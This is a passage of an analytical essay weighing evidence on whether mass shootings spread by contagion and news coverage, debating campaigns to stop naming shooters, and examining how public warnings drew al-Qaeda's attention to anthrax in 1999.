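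Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that the comparison with random dates could not have found the effect. Lankford and Tomek had counted only whether each killing came within 14 days of the one before. Random timing predicts that about 69 percent would, and the contagion model predicts 71 percent. The figures are close because the contagion model predicts more killings than random timing in the first few days after an attack and fewer after about a week, and these differences nearly cancel by day 14.

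With only 232 killings, the share would vary by about three percentage points through chance alone, so the actual figure of 71 percent is weak evidence for contagion even though it appears to favor it. Distinguishing 69 from 71 percent would take about 2,100 killings, or more than 70 years of data at the same rate. Towers and colleagues are therefore right that this test provides almost no evidence for or against an effect of the size they had estimated.

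They then compared the two models on the full set of gaps, day by day, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The contagion model scored 260.8 and random timing scored 272.3, mainly because there were more killings in the first few days after an attack than random timing predicts. They repeated the comparison on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017, using the models they had fitted to the earlier years, and the contagion model scored better by a similar margin. Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting old data, so this second result is their best evidence.

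Whether mass shootings set off further shootings is still open to doubt. The contagion model fits the data better than the random model, but part of the reason may be that it lets the background rate of killings change, while the random model holds the rate constant. The newer data also have features that don't look like contagion. Only 62 percent of the killings came within 14 days of the one before. The gaps averaged 13.4 days, and random gaps with that average would have a variance of about 180. Contagion should raise the variance by producing more short gaps and more long ones, but the actual variance was 148. With only 102 killings, this may be chance, but the newer data still confirm contagion less clearly than the models' scores suggest.

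The reply also does not address Lankford and Tomek's comparison of killings by public attention. That comparison tests the role of the news more directly, although it must have had even fewer killings in each group.

Other researchers have tested longer lists for randomness. *Random Acts of Violence* (2017) examined 323 mass killings from January 2006 to October 2016 and found that they appeared evenly spread over the decade. Killings of the same type, such as family or public killings, also appeared "memoryless", meaning that the chance of another tomorrow does not depend on how long ago the last one was. Contagion would make that chance highest just after an attack. But the test started by assuming randomness, and it could lack the statistical power to detect a modest contagion effect, as the 14-day count could.

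Two of the researchers behind that study have since drawn a less definite conclusion. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, modelled public mass killings as random events with a constant average rate, counted at regular intervals. They detected no prominent contagion but found some evidence of a subtle effect, according to the literature review in Diouane and Silver (2026), *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*.

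### Rising rates that look like contagion

Towers and colleagues assumed that contagion fades exponentially. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how it fades. A Hawkes process is a self-exciting model. Their method starts with a guess at the probability that each shooting arose on its own and the probability that it came from each earlier one. It uses these probabilities to estimate the background rate and the strength of contagion at different delays, then recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until they stop changing. They applied it to four American databases.

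| Database | Period | Shootings | Branching ratio | Further shootings within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

These estimates are much larger than those of Towers and colleagues, and the largest is hard to believe. A branching ratio of 0.90 implies nine further shootings (0.90/(1 − 0.90)) for every one that arises independently, so contagion would account for nine out of ten shootings in the Brady list.

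A more likely explanation is that the model counts changes in the background rate as contagion. Suppose shootings double over ten years because of the economy or the supply of guns, and no shooting influences another. Boyd and Molyneux assume a constant background rate, so their model cannot represent this rise as a change in the background. It fits a low background rate to the early years and attributes the extra shootings in later years to earlier ones. The Mother Jones results are consistent with this explanation. About 98 percent of the shootings attributed to earlier attacks came more than two weeks after the attack that supposedly set them off, and 40 percent of all the shootings on the list happened in its last five years. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a single background rate may be too simple for these data.

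Seasons can mislead the model in the same way over shorter periods. The Gun Violence Archive counts any incident in which at least four people are shot. *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) shows that the archive recorded more than one a day in June, July and August but fewer than one every two days in January. A model that expects the same number all year will tend to count summer shootings as set off by earlier ones, when they are close together because of the season. This could be why the archive has the highest estimate for the first 14 days.

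The background rate of mass killings can also fall quickly. *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real*, a Northeastern University opinion article by the manager of a national database, reports that the United States had fewer mass killings in 2025 than in any year since at least 2006, after a 60 percent decline in two years.

Boyd and Molyneux also examined whether shootings with more victims set off more further shootings. In all four databases, shootings in the category with the most victims set off fewer than those in the category with the fewest. The deadliest attacks presumably receive the most coverage, so they should be the most contagious if news coverage spreads the effect. The estimates are very uncertain, but they do not support the idea that publicity drives contagion.

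Diouane and Silver's own study has a similar problem with the background rate. They used 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 to test whether an attacker's fate affects the fate of later attackers. They estimate that each shooting whose perpetrator survived sets off 0.34 shootings whose perpetrator dies at the scene (0.09 to 0.81), after an average of 20 days. When they split the data at 2000, this ratio was about 0.1 in the earlier period and 0.23 in the later one, where the average delay was about four days. Both ratios are lower than the estimate for the whole period. A long-term rise in shootings would produce this pattern in a model with a constant background rate, even if there were no contagion between the two periods. The model also restricts every ratio to between 0 and 1, so its estimates are always above zero.

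### Foreign disasters and the evening news

All of these studies infer contagion from the dates of shootings. Jetter and Walker tried to measure the effect of news coverage. For January 2013 to June 2016, they compared the share of ABC's evening news that went to segments with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline with the number of shootings in the Gun Violence Archive over the following seven days.

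A simple comparison of news coverage and shootings cannot show which causes which. A violent summer might raise both, or a political crisis might push shootings off the news while making them more likely. Economists often deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Jetter and Walker used worldwide deaths from wildfires and extreme temperatures. When many people die in a heat wave in another country, ABC has less time for shootings, but the heat wave should have no other influence on a potential attacker in Ohio.

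The calculation first estimates how much disaster deaths reduced coverage of shootings, then tests whether that reduction predicted fewer shootings the next week. If fewer shootings follow when coverage drops slightly for reasons unconnected with American violence, coverage is a plausible cause of shootings.

Jetter and Walker found no relationship between coverage and later shootings without the instrument, once they adjusted for season, weekday and recent violence. When they used the instrument, each additional percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more shootings over the following week. Coverage averaged 3.7 percent, so it would cause about three of the roughly five shootings in a typical week. They put this share at 55 percent of all mass shootings in their abstract and 58 percent in their introduction. The effect peaked at around seven days and disappeared after 10 to 12.

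Some of their checks supported the result. Coverage had no effect on shootings in the previous week, which it could not have caused, and leaving out disasters in the United States hardly changed the result. The design is also sound in principle because it avoids the main weakness of date-based studies. But the estimated effect is so large that its implications are hard to accept.

Taken literally, the estimate means that 18 more seconds of ABC News coverage of shootings, or one percentage point of a 30-minute programme, would cause almost one more mass shooting within a week. This is less absurd than it sounds, because ABC stands in for all national coverage, and its rivals' coverage rose and fell with its own. But on the day with the most coverage, shootings took up 96 percent of the programme, and the estimate implies about 79 additional shootings in the week after that day. The highest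 number on any single day in the data was six. The true effect probably levels off at high coverage, in which case the average effect cannot be extended to every day.

The kinds of shooting in the data are another difficulty. According to The Trace, most mass shootings happen in private or arise from a specific dispute, and many get little national attention. For news to cause 55 percent of mass shootings, it would have to cause many family killings and gang shootings as well as attacks on strangers. When Jetter and Walker counted victims instead of incidents, average coverage explained 96 percent of the deaths, which leaves almost nothing for all other causes.

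The 55 percent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 to 90 percent of shootings, and the estimate falls to 32 percent when Jetter and Walker stop the data at the end of 2015. The instrument also depends heavily on a few days. Economists commonly want an F statistic, which measures how strongly an instrument predicts the suspected cause, of at least ten. Here it was 14, but it dropped to 8.2 when Jetter and Walker removed the four days with the most disaster deaths. With an instrument that weak, a chance lull in shootings after one large disaster could strongly influence the result.

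They also describe the disaster deaths incorrectly. Their summary table gives the deaths in units of 10,000 with a daily maximum of 22.3, which would mean that heat, cold or wildfire killed 223,000 people in a day. That cannot be right. A wrong label would not alter the estimated effect of coverage, because changing the units of the instrument affects both steps equally, but it does make the data harder to check.

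The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), uses stricter data and covers a longer period, from 2006 to 2017. It found that an increase of one standard deviation in shooting news raised mass shootings by 73 percent of a standard deviation. The data contain about 274 shootings in 4,383 days, or 0.44 a week. If weekly counts vary as they would for random events, their standard deviation is about 0.66, and 73 percent of that is 0.48 shootings. A week that followed coverage one standard deviation above average would therefore have more than twice the usual number of mass shootings.

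In the same terms, the 2018 estimate was far larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, or 8.7 percentage points, implied 7.2 additional shootings a week, or about 2.6 standard deviations. The two figures come from different data and are not strictly comparable, but the newer one is easier to believe. It is still much larger than the effect of a celebrity's suicide, which raises suicides by an average of about 13 percent. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Towers and colleagues. In 2018, when Jetter and Walker used the USA Today list of mass killings, average coverage explained 79 percent of them. Towers and colleagues had used an earlier part of the same list and estimated that contagion of any kind accounted for about 30 percent of the killings. The intervals overlap only because both are wide.

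Jetter and Walker also examined why coverage might have this effect. The total number of murders did not change with shooting news, so the coverage does not seem to encourage killing in general. Attackers also did not seem to avoid the Olympics or the Super Bowl, when a shooting would predictably get less attention, as people seeking fame might. Mass shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest attacks. This is useful evidence because current levels of violence cannot affect the date of an anniversary. But it may only mean that some people who had already decided to attack chose a symbolic date, which would change the timing of shootings without increasing their number.

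### Attacks on the public

The criminologist James Alan Fox distrusts clustered dates as evidence of contagion, because shootings can cluster for other reasons. School shootings, for example, can happen only when school is in session. In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021), he and four colleagues looked for contagion using both the dates of shootings and the news coverage of them. They included only public mass shootings since 2000, the kind most likely to make the national news, and measured coverage by counting stories in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television programmes and from the Associated Press.

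Fox and colleagues found that public mass shootings caused large increases in coverage, especially in the first three days. The coverage had little effect on the number of shootings that followed, and the dates appeared to rule out a strong tendency for one shooting to set off others. Their study is better evidence about the role of the news than a model fitted to dates alone, and it covers far more outlets than Jetter and Walker's single programme. But it had no equivalent of the foreign disasters, so some other influence could have hidden an effect of coverage. It also included few shootings, because it left out the family and gang killings that make up much of the other lists.

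Diouane and Silver list only 200 public shootings over 58 years. A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to detect strong contagion, but perhaps not weak contagion. If the shootings had happened at random and at a steady rate, there would be about 26 cases, give or take five, of one shooting following another within two weeks. A branching ratio of 0.30 with a 13-day delay would add some 40 more, which would be hard to miss. A ratio of 0.05 would add six or seven, which researchers could easily mistake for chance.

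Short-term contagion among public shootings is therefore probably weaker than the 0.30 that Towers and colleagues estimated for mass killings in general, but nobody has enough data to distinguish a weak effect from none. These models also cover only the days and weeks after an attack, so they would not detect someone imitating an attacker from years before.

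## The campaign to stop naming mass shooters

The evidence that attackers imitate attacks from years earlier comes mostly from their journals, computers and police interviews. Langman (2017), in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, collected 32 cases, mainly school shootings, in which attackers' words or files showed that they admired an earlier attacker or wanted fame. Some had researched earlier attacks at length. Others visited the site of an earlier attack or timed their own for an anniversary.

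Supporters of the campaign to stop naming mass shooters argue that news coverage rewards attackers with fame and makes them role models for others. They say that if newsrooms withhold an attacker's name and face, they take away part of that reward and leave future attackers with fewer famous attackers to copy.

### Attackers who wanted fame

Some attackers almost certainly want to be famous. *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, but Report Everything Else* (Lankford and Madfis, 2018) cites 24 clear examples documented in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters* (Lankford, 2016). One attacker sent a video to a television network, and another called a local station during his attack.

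Fame-seekers are a minority, though. A study that criminologist Jason Silva discussed with the psychology news site PsyPost identified 45 among 308 mass shooters, about one in seven. The New York Times mentioned 96 percent of the fame-seekers at least once, compared with 74 percent of the others. Lankford found that fame-seekers kill and wound more than twice as many people on average as other shooters. Both comparisons may exaggerate the difference, because police and reporters investigate the deadliest attacks most thoroughly and so are more likely to find a note or video that reveals the motive. Jetter and Walker found that attackers did not seem to avoid striking during the Olympics or the Super Bowl, which is also some evidence against a widespread wish for publicity.

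The 1999 attack at Columbine High School in Colorado has the most known imitators. Lankford and Madfis cite a 2015 count that linked it to at least 21 shootings and 53 foiled plots in the United States over 15 years. Studies of attack dates leave out foiled plots, so they miss most of the imitation in this count. Lankford and Madfis also cite Langman as the source for at least 32 attackers who took the two Columbine shooters as role models. That figure seems to come from *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats* (2016), Langman's running list, which mixes documented evidence with speculation. Langman warns readers not to treat the list as proof of contagion.

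Copycat mass shooters can attack years after the shooters they imitate. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, reports that Lankford and Silva studied 205 shooters with a documented link to an earlier one. The average gap between the two attacks was nearly eight years, and almost 80 percent of the imitators attacked more than a year after their role model. Such delayed imitation is different from short-term contagion, for which Diouane and Silver call the evidence mixed. Lankford and Madfis confuse the two when they repeat the claim that one attack raises the risk of another for two weeks, although Lankford's own study with Tomek had found no evidence of that.

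Lankford and Silva also compared the pairs of imitators and role models with random pairs. Imitators shared their role model's sex in 98 percent of cases, which means little because nearly all mass shooters are men. They were also nearly three times as likely as the random pairs to choose the same type of location, which is better evidence of copying. But a teenager's hatred of his school might lead him both to admire school shooters and to attack the school, even if he would have attacked it without their example.

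None of these studies has a comparison group of people who were fascinated by Columbine and never hurt anyone. Langman warns that influence is not causation, since a person already heading toward violence may look for a model. The statements show that attackers studied and admired one another, but we can't infer from them how many would not have attacked if the earlier attackers had remained anonymous.

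### What the campaigns ask for

Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son Alex in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. Its *Q & A with Our Founders* asks journalists to name an attacker no more than once in each piece and never in a headline. Journalists may publish the name and photograph freely if this could help police catch an attacker who is still at large. A second campaign, Don't Name Them, comes from a centre at Texas State University that trains police to respond to active shooters. The campaign wants coverage to focus on victims, survivors and the people who stop attacks.

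Lankford and Madfis propose stricter rules on identifying the shooter and almost no other rules. The table compares their plan with No Notoriety's requests and the WHO rules on reporting suicide.

| Detail | No Notoriety | Lankford and Madfis | WHO's rules on suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Once per piece, never in a headline | Never, even for past attackers | Allowed |
| Photograph | Not at the top of the front page | Only with the face obscured | Avoid |
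| Manifesto or suicide note | Never print a manifesto | Allowed | Leave out the details |
| Method | No rule | As much detail as desired | Avoid |
| Emphasis | Victims, survivors and heroes | Left to the journalist | Coping and sources of help |

People often confuse these positions. In December 2018 a US federal commission on school safety recommended that the media adopt No Notoriety's approach. The commission's report kept the Parkland school shooting suspect's name out of the main text but printed it in footnotes, according to Education Week (2018). The Teveses complained to the Associated Press (2018) that the commission had misrepresented them, because they had never told the media to omit names entirely.

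The campaigns differ from the suicide rules mainly in trying to deny attackers status, rather than to keep readers from learning or dwelling on a method. Lankford and Madfis want news outlets to publish the other details because researchers depend on news reports and because relatives who know the warning signs may alert the police. Lankford told The Journalist's Resource that reporters can tell the whole story using a label such as "the 2016 Orlando shooter" instead of a name.

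Langman's cases partly support this choice. Most of the attackers he studied were drawn to their role models for personal reasons, not to learn techniques. However, they were often drawn by the role model's life story, which Lankford and Madfis would let newspapers print in full. Some wrote about how similar they were to an earlier attacker. In 1988, a man in South Carolina attacked a school after reportedly spending time every day reading a magazine article about a woman who had shot schoolchildren. He said afterward that he could understand her. The article might have affected him just as much without her name and photograph.

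### Christchurch

In March 2019 a gunman killed dozens of worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern said the gunman had wanted notoriety and promised that "he will, when I speak, be nameless" (Baumgartner, Bermejo and colleagues, *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*). About a week after the attack, New Zealand's chief censor banned his manifesto, making it a crime to possess or share.

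Five of the country's main news organisations then agreed on how to cover the trial. RNZ's *Christchurch mosque shootings* (2019) lists the terms:

- limit coverage of statements that promote white supremacist or terrorist ideology, including the manifesto, as far as open justice allows;
- do not report or broadcast messages, symbols or hand signals that promote white supremacist ideology, and pixelate any that cannot be kept out of a picture;
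- send experienced journalists wherever possible.

The agreement was meant to keep the accused man from using the court as a platform. RNZ's editor-in-chief said the organisations would not be "pawns" in an attempt to spread propaganda, according to iMediaEthics' *Christchurch Mosque Shootings*. The agreement did not promise to withhold his name, and RNZ's article about it named him. He pleaded guilty, so there was no full trial to test the agreement.

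Coverage of the attack itself varied widely between countries. Baumgartner and colleagues checked it against guidelines from groups that want the media to avoid amplifying terrorism. Their sample contained 6,337 stories from 508 outlets in five English-speaking countries, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. The Columbia Journalism Review, which published the analysis, reports that the Guardian's US edition broke all seven guidelines and the BBC broke six. The New Zealand Herald broke four, more than nearly any other outlet in the country. These totals count each broken guideline once, however often an outlet broke it, so they may make outlets that published many stories look worse. Facebook users shared one BBC story, which gave both the attacker's name and the title of his manifesto, almost 700,000 times.

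In *The proximity filter*, Ellis and Muller (2020) found a similar contrast between New Zealand's media, which concentrated on the victims and resisted the gunman's attempts at publicity, and Australia's, which covered him at length. Only 8 percent of Australian stories focused on the victims, according to the NZ Herald. Ellis and Muller attribute the difference to distance, arguing that journalists close to an attack feel more for the people it hurt. The researcher Susanna Every-Palmer told RNZ (2020) that editors were horrified at the idea of helping the gunman get attention. If revulsion and closeness produced the restraint, a written guideline may not produce it in newsrooms far from an attack.

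Later attackers cited Christchurch anyway, including the men who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, and a store in El Paso, Texas, in 2019, and a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. New Zealand could not control foreign newspapers or the internet, so this doesn't prove that restraint is useless. But these attackers shared an ideology with the Christchurch gunman, who had himself cited the man who attacked a church in Charleston in 2015. Withholding a name would probably do less to deter attackers like these than to deter someone who mainly wants to be famous.

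### Compliance and effect elsewhere

Newsrooms can cover an attack thoroughly without naming the attacker. Many Finnish outlets refused to publish the name of the attacker in the 2008 Kauhajoki school shooting, which came less than a year after one in Jokela. Langman lists the Jokela attacker as a role model for the Kauhajoki attacker, so Finnish editors had a recent example of apparent imitation. When a 17-year-old attacked a school in La Loche, Canada, in 2016, the police could not disclose his identity because of his age. A national newspaper still published a moment-by-moment reconstruction, with interviews about the bullying he had suffered.

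Lankford and Madfis list several American television presenters who have stopped naming attackers. The No Notoriety campaign says that most of Denver's media followed its approach during the Aurora trial and that People magazine adopted a policy based on it. These are the campaign's own claims about its success, and they don't establish how often American newsrooms comply.

The evidence on attacks is weaker still. Lankford and Madfis predict that their plan would deter some people, but they do not test this prediction. None of the research described here shows that fewer attacks followed when newsrooms withheld names. Recent work has added to the evidence on imitation but has not tested whether withholding names prevents attacks. *Tiroteos en masa y efecto imitador* (De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil, 2025) examines 21 copycat mass shootings outside the United States between 1999 and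 2022, fewer than one a year. Diouane and Silver's 2026 study does not compare named attackers with unnamed ones.

It would be very difficult to test directly whether withholding names prevents attacks. Suppose it stopped every fame-seeker and nobody else, reducing attacks by one-seventh. By a rough calculation, researchers would need a period in which about 190 attacks were expected for that reduction to be twice the typical random variation in the count. At the average rate on Diouane and Silver's list of public mass shootings, that would take about 55 years. A smaller effect would take longer to detect, and any benefit would appear slowly if imitators wait eight years on average before attacking.

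The possible benefit is also smaller than some campaigners believe. Caren Teves told the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics, in *When coverage is what they want*, that her son and "thousands of others" would be alive if coverage had changed right after Columbine. Nobody can know whether he would have lived. But the public mass shootings on Diouane and Silver's list, which goes back to 1966, killed 1,438 people in total, so "thousands" can't be right for attacks of this kind. Preventing even a few deaths would still justify leaving out a name, if readers lose little by it.

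### Admirers online

A newspaper's restraint has little effect on people who already admire attackers and talk to one another online. Langman describes how a forum can give a lonely person a peer group in which an interest in mass murder seems normal. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had written on one such forum that mass murderers were "the cool kids", and nobody objected. Attackers can also attract admirers after they are jailed. The federal commission reported that the Parkland suspect had received greeting cards, letters of encouragement and money.

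Lankford and Madfis accept that names will leak, but argue that fame-seekers want everyone to know who they are and would not settle for a forum. No Notoriety similarly says that anyone can post on the internet but few people reach the front page of the New York Times. That may be true of some attackers, but one of Lankford and Madfis's own examples, the gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, checked social media during the attack to see whether he had "gone viral". A forum may be a large enough audience for an attacker who wants the approval of other people who admire past attackers.

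The long delays make this harder, because an imitator can learn about an attack from archives, documentaries and old forum posts years after newspapers stop covering it. Lankford and Madfis want the media to stop naming past attackers too, but this would not remove what is already online. They also want social media companies to disable attackers' accounts quickly, which could limit what spreads in the first hours.

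Researchers also add to the supply of material about shooters. At least two attackers owned a book by Langman about school shooters. *The Influence of Columbine*, on SchoolShooters.info, offers a downloadable poster that diagrams the attacks Columbine influenced. The poster could help an investigator recognise a threat, but it might also appeal to people who admire the shooters.

### Objections from editors

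Some journalists argue that anonymity protects attackers from scrutiny. The New Republic makes this case about white nationalist violence, arguing that the public needs to know who the attackers are and which movements they belong to. This is a strong objection to ignoring an attacker altogether, and it partly applies to the New Zealand agreement. It is weaker against Lankford and Madfis's proposal, which would let reporters describe an attacker's beliefs, contacts and history in full. But without the name, readers would still struggle to check court records or find out whether the police had missed earlier warnings.

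The journalist Josh Marshall objects that refusing to name attackers lets people feel they are doing something when they are not, and the blog post *Naming names of shooters* finds his argument persuasive. His suspicion has some basis, since Lankford and Madfis recommend their plan partly because progress on gun laws seems politically impossible. But restraint in coverage need not prevent other measures. Every-Palmer thinks New Zealand's coverage, which discussed gun law at length, helped bring about a legislative response markedly different from those usually seen abroad.

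Withholding a name can also encourage rumour. If newspapers decline to confirm who the attacker was, people online may blame someone innocent, and no authoritative report will correct them. But news outlets that name people quickly can also make mistakes, as several did after the Sandy Hook shooting when they identified the attacker's brother as the attacker.

Poynter (2013) recommends something between anonymity and celebrity, and No Notoriety's limit of one mention per piece is close to that. Naming the shooter once, after confirmation, low in the story and without a portrait, would address most of the worries about rumour and accountability. It would give up some of the deterrence that Lankford and Madfis hope for, but nobody has measured how large that effect is.

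## Warnings about anthrax and the people who heard them

Mass shooters' journals sometimes show whom they admired. The closest equivalent for weapons of mass harm is a set of al-Qaeda's office files. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100. They were stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, according to his later article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004). One computer, used mainly by Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, held nearly a thousand documents.

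On April 15, 1999, Zawahiri sent a message to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, a 2009 review, prints part of it. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that although the weapons were dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make from materials that were easy to get. This is almost exactly what Bostrom means by an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to information that is already available.

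The message is unusually good evidence because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no public to impress. It explains how al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons, but the group already wanted weapons of mass harm. Bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and the Combating Terrorism Center traces al-Qaeda's committee on such weapons to the early 1990s. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during that decade. The warnings therefore did not supply the motive, and at most directed the group toward a particular kind of weapon.

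### Which warnings Zawahiri meant

The memo does not identify the warnings. One candidate is a November 1997 television appearance in which William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of him with the sugar allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan.

The match is imperfect because Zawahiri described repeated statements about how easy the weapons were to make, while Cohen's demonstration was about how many people they could kill. Zawahiri may have meant American warnings in general.

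George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since the attack might have interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons and the warnings might then have drawn its attention to germs. If the Tokyo attack mattered more, silence from American officials would have changed less, because no government could have kept an attack like that out of the news. Aum Shinrikyo had also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, four years before Cohen's broadcast, so a group could think of the weapon without his warning.

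Some warnings were also exaggerated. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes Milton Leitenberg, an American expert on biological weapons, who wrote that the threat had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. It is hard to establish whether officials did so deliberately, but the memo supports his concern about the effect. The claim that the weapons were simple to make impressed Zawahiri, and al-Qaeda soon found that they were not. A false claim like this is not an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, but it can still attract a would-be attacker. Officials can drop it without depriving the public of anything useful.

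Prominent warnings continued after the memo became public. Leitenberg lists several from autumn 2008. In one, a policy group called a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon in the hands of terrorists the greatest single threat to the United States.

### What came of the programme

The Combating Terrorism Center says Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes Cullison's article, which also gives 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* reports that Zawahiri chose a head for the programme that year, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* dates it to "around 1999". These accounts draw at least partly on the same computer files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

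Al-Qaeda's programme began in 1999, about a year and a half after Cohen's broadcast. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, puts the start in 2001, but it cites Cullison and the Combating Terrorism Center, whose accounts both give 1999. The 2001 date may refer to later laboratory work, since the US commission on the September 11 attacks reported that an al-Qaeda recruit spent several months of that year trying to grow anthrax.

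Atanda and colleagues also present the case as a warning about scientific publishing. They write that al-Qaeda, guided only by open literature, copied methods from journal articles, built a basic high-containment laboratory and began growing anthrax. The evidence for this is thin. The articles on Zawahiri's reading list dated from the middle of the twentieth century, and the newest of the three books was from 1964. In the same memo, he told Atef that hiring a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The only high-containment laboratory mentioned in the Combating Terrorism Center's account is one in Europe that a recruit said he had visited. The case is better evidence that warnings can attract interest than that journals showed al-Qaeda how to produce anthrax.

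The programme had a proposed starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's first specialist was a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled to Europe and wrote back that he needed more money. He could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax or the vaccine to protect staff, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The second was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

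Progress reports in the files conflict. According to the Los Angeles Times, one describes "significant progress" within months, while in another Zawahiri calls some early work, apparently on a chemical weapon, "wasted effort and money". In February 2002 the commander of American forces in Afghanistan said his troops had examined more than 110 sites and found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon.

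Some experts think the programme was more dangerous than this record suggests. Harvard's Belfer Center calls the anthrax project sophisticated. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda's scientists obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that the biological programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. It mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had isolated its main agent, but questioned whether they were reliable.

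The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a strain. A harmless one, used in animal vaccines, was available in Kabul, and Harmouch does not specify which kind al-Qaeda had. The invasion ended the work in Kandahar, and nobody knows what al-Qaeda would have achieved there with another five years. It apparently failed to get a dangerous strain in the two and a half years it had, and getting one is only the first of several difficult steps. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, also failed with anthrax.

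Later warnings did not visibly help other groups get further, though they may have helped sustain their ambition to acquire biological weapons. In February 2009 a Kuwaiti professor told al-Jazeera's viewers that one person could carry enough anthrax to kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, a claim much like Cohen's. That April the Islamic State of Iraq, an insurgent group, said that fighters had "great need" of chemical and biological weapons. Yet the Combating Terrorism Center found that the jihadist manuals then online contained almost nothing about biological agents.

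Al-Qaeda has needed less prompting to notice the power of disease since 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated it more effectively than any official could. Harmouch quotes the group's commentary on the pandemic, which dwelt on ruined economies and on armies "pinned down by an invisible enemy". A new article with the general message that germs can cause mass harm therefore probably adds little, but one that singles out a promising approach among many could still save an attacker time.

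### Anthrax hoaxes

An anthrax hoax doesn't require a laboratory. In the late 1990s, while officials were warning about anthrax on television, American police and the FBI dealt with a wave of hoax letters and calls. A larger wave followed in autumn 2001, after someone posted letters containing real anthrax to news organisations and two senators, killing five people.

The timing fits the idea that publicity encouraged the hoaxes. Publicity can help a hoaxer by supplying the idea and by frightening the person who opens the envelope. A threat involving a disease nobody had heard of would cause much less alarm. A real attack would kill people whether or not they had heard of anthrax, so hoaxes should be more sensitive to news coverage than attacks.

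Some of the increase could have come from better reporting, since people who have just heard a warning are more likely to call the police. But better reporting can add only letters that would otherwise have gone unreported. Suppose recipients report half of all hoax letters in an ordinary year, and the police hear of 50. If everyone reports the following year, the count will double to 100 without any extra hoaxes. If it rises to 250, at least 150 of those letters are additional. Anthrax threats are alarming enough that most people would probably report them in any year, so better reporting is unlikely to multiply the number of reported letters many times over.

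Hardly anyone calls the police about spilled sugar or talcum powder in an ordinary year, but thousands of people may do so during a scare. These calls are false alarms, not hoaxes, so any total that includes them exaggerates how many people imitated earlier hoaxes. The problem is worst for the second wave, when an ordinary envelope could seem threatening. That wave also followed real deaths, so it can't show what warnings alone would have done.

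The 2001 letters are poor evidence that publicity leads to successful attacks. The FBI concluded that the sender was an American government scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, though he never stood trial and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, he already had the knowledge and access that al-Qaeda lacked, and he did not need to learn about anthrax from television. The publicity might still have influenced when or why he acted.

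### Tylenol and vehicle attacks

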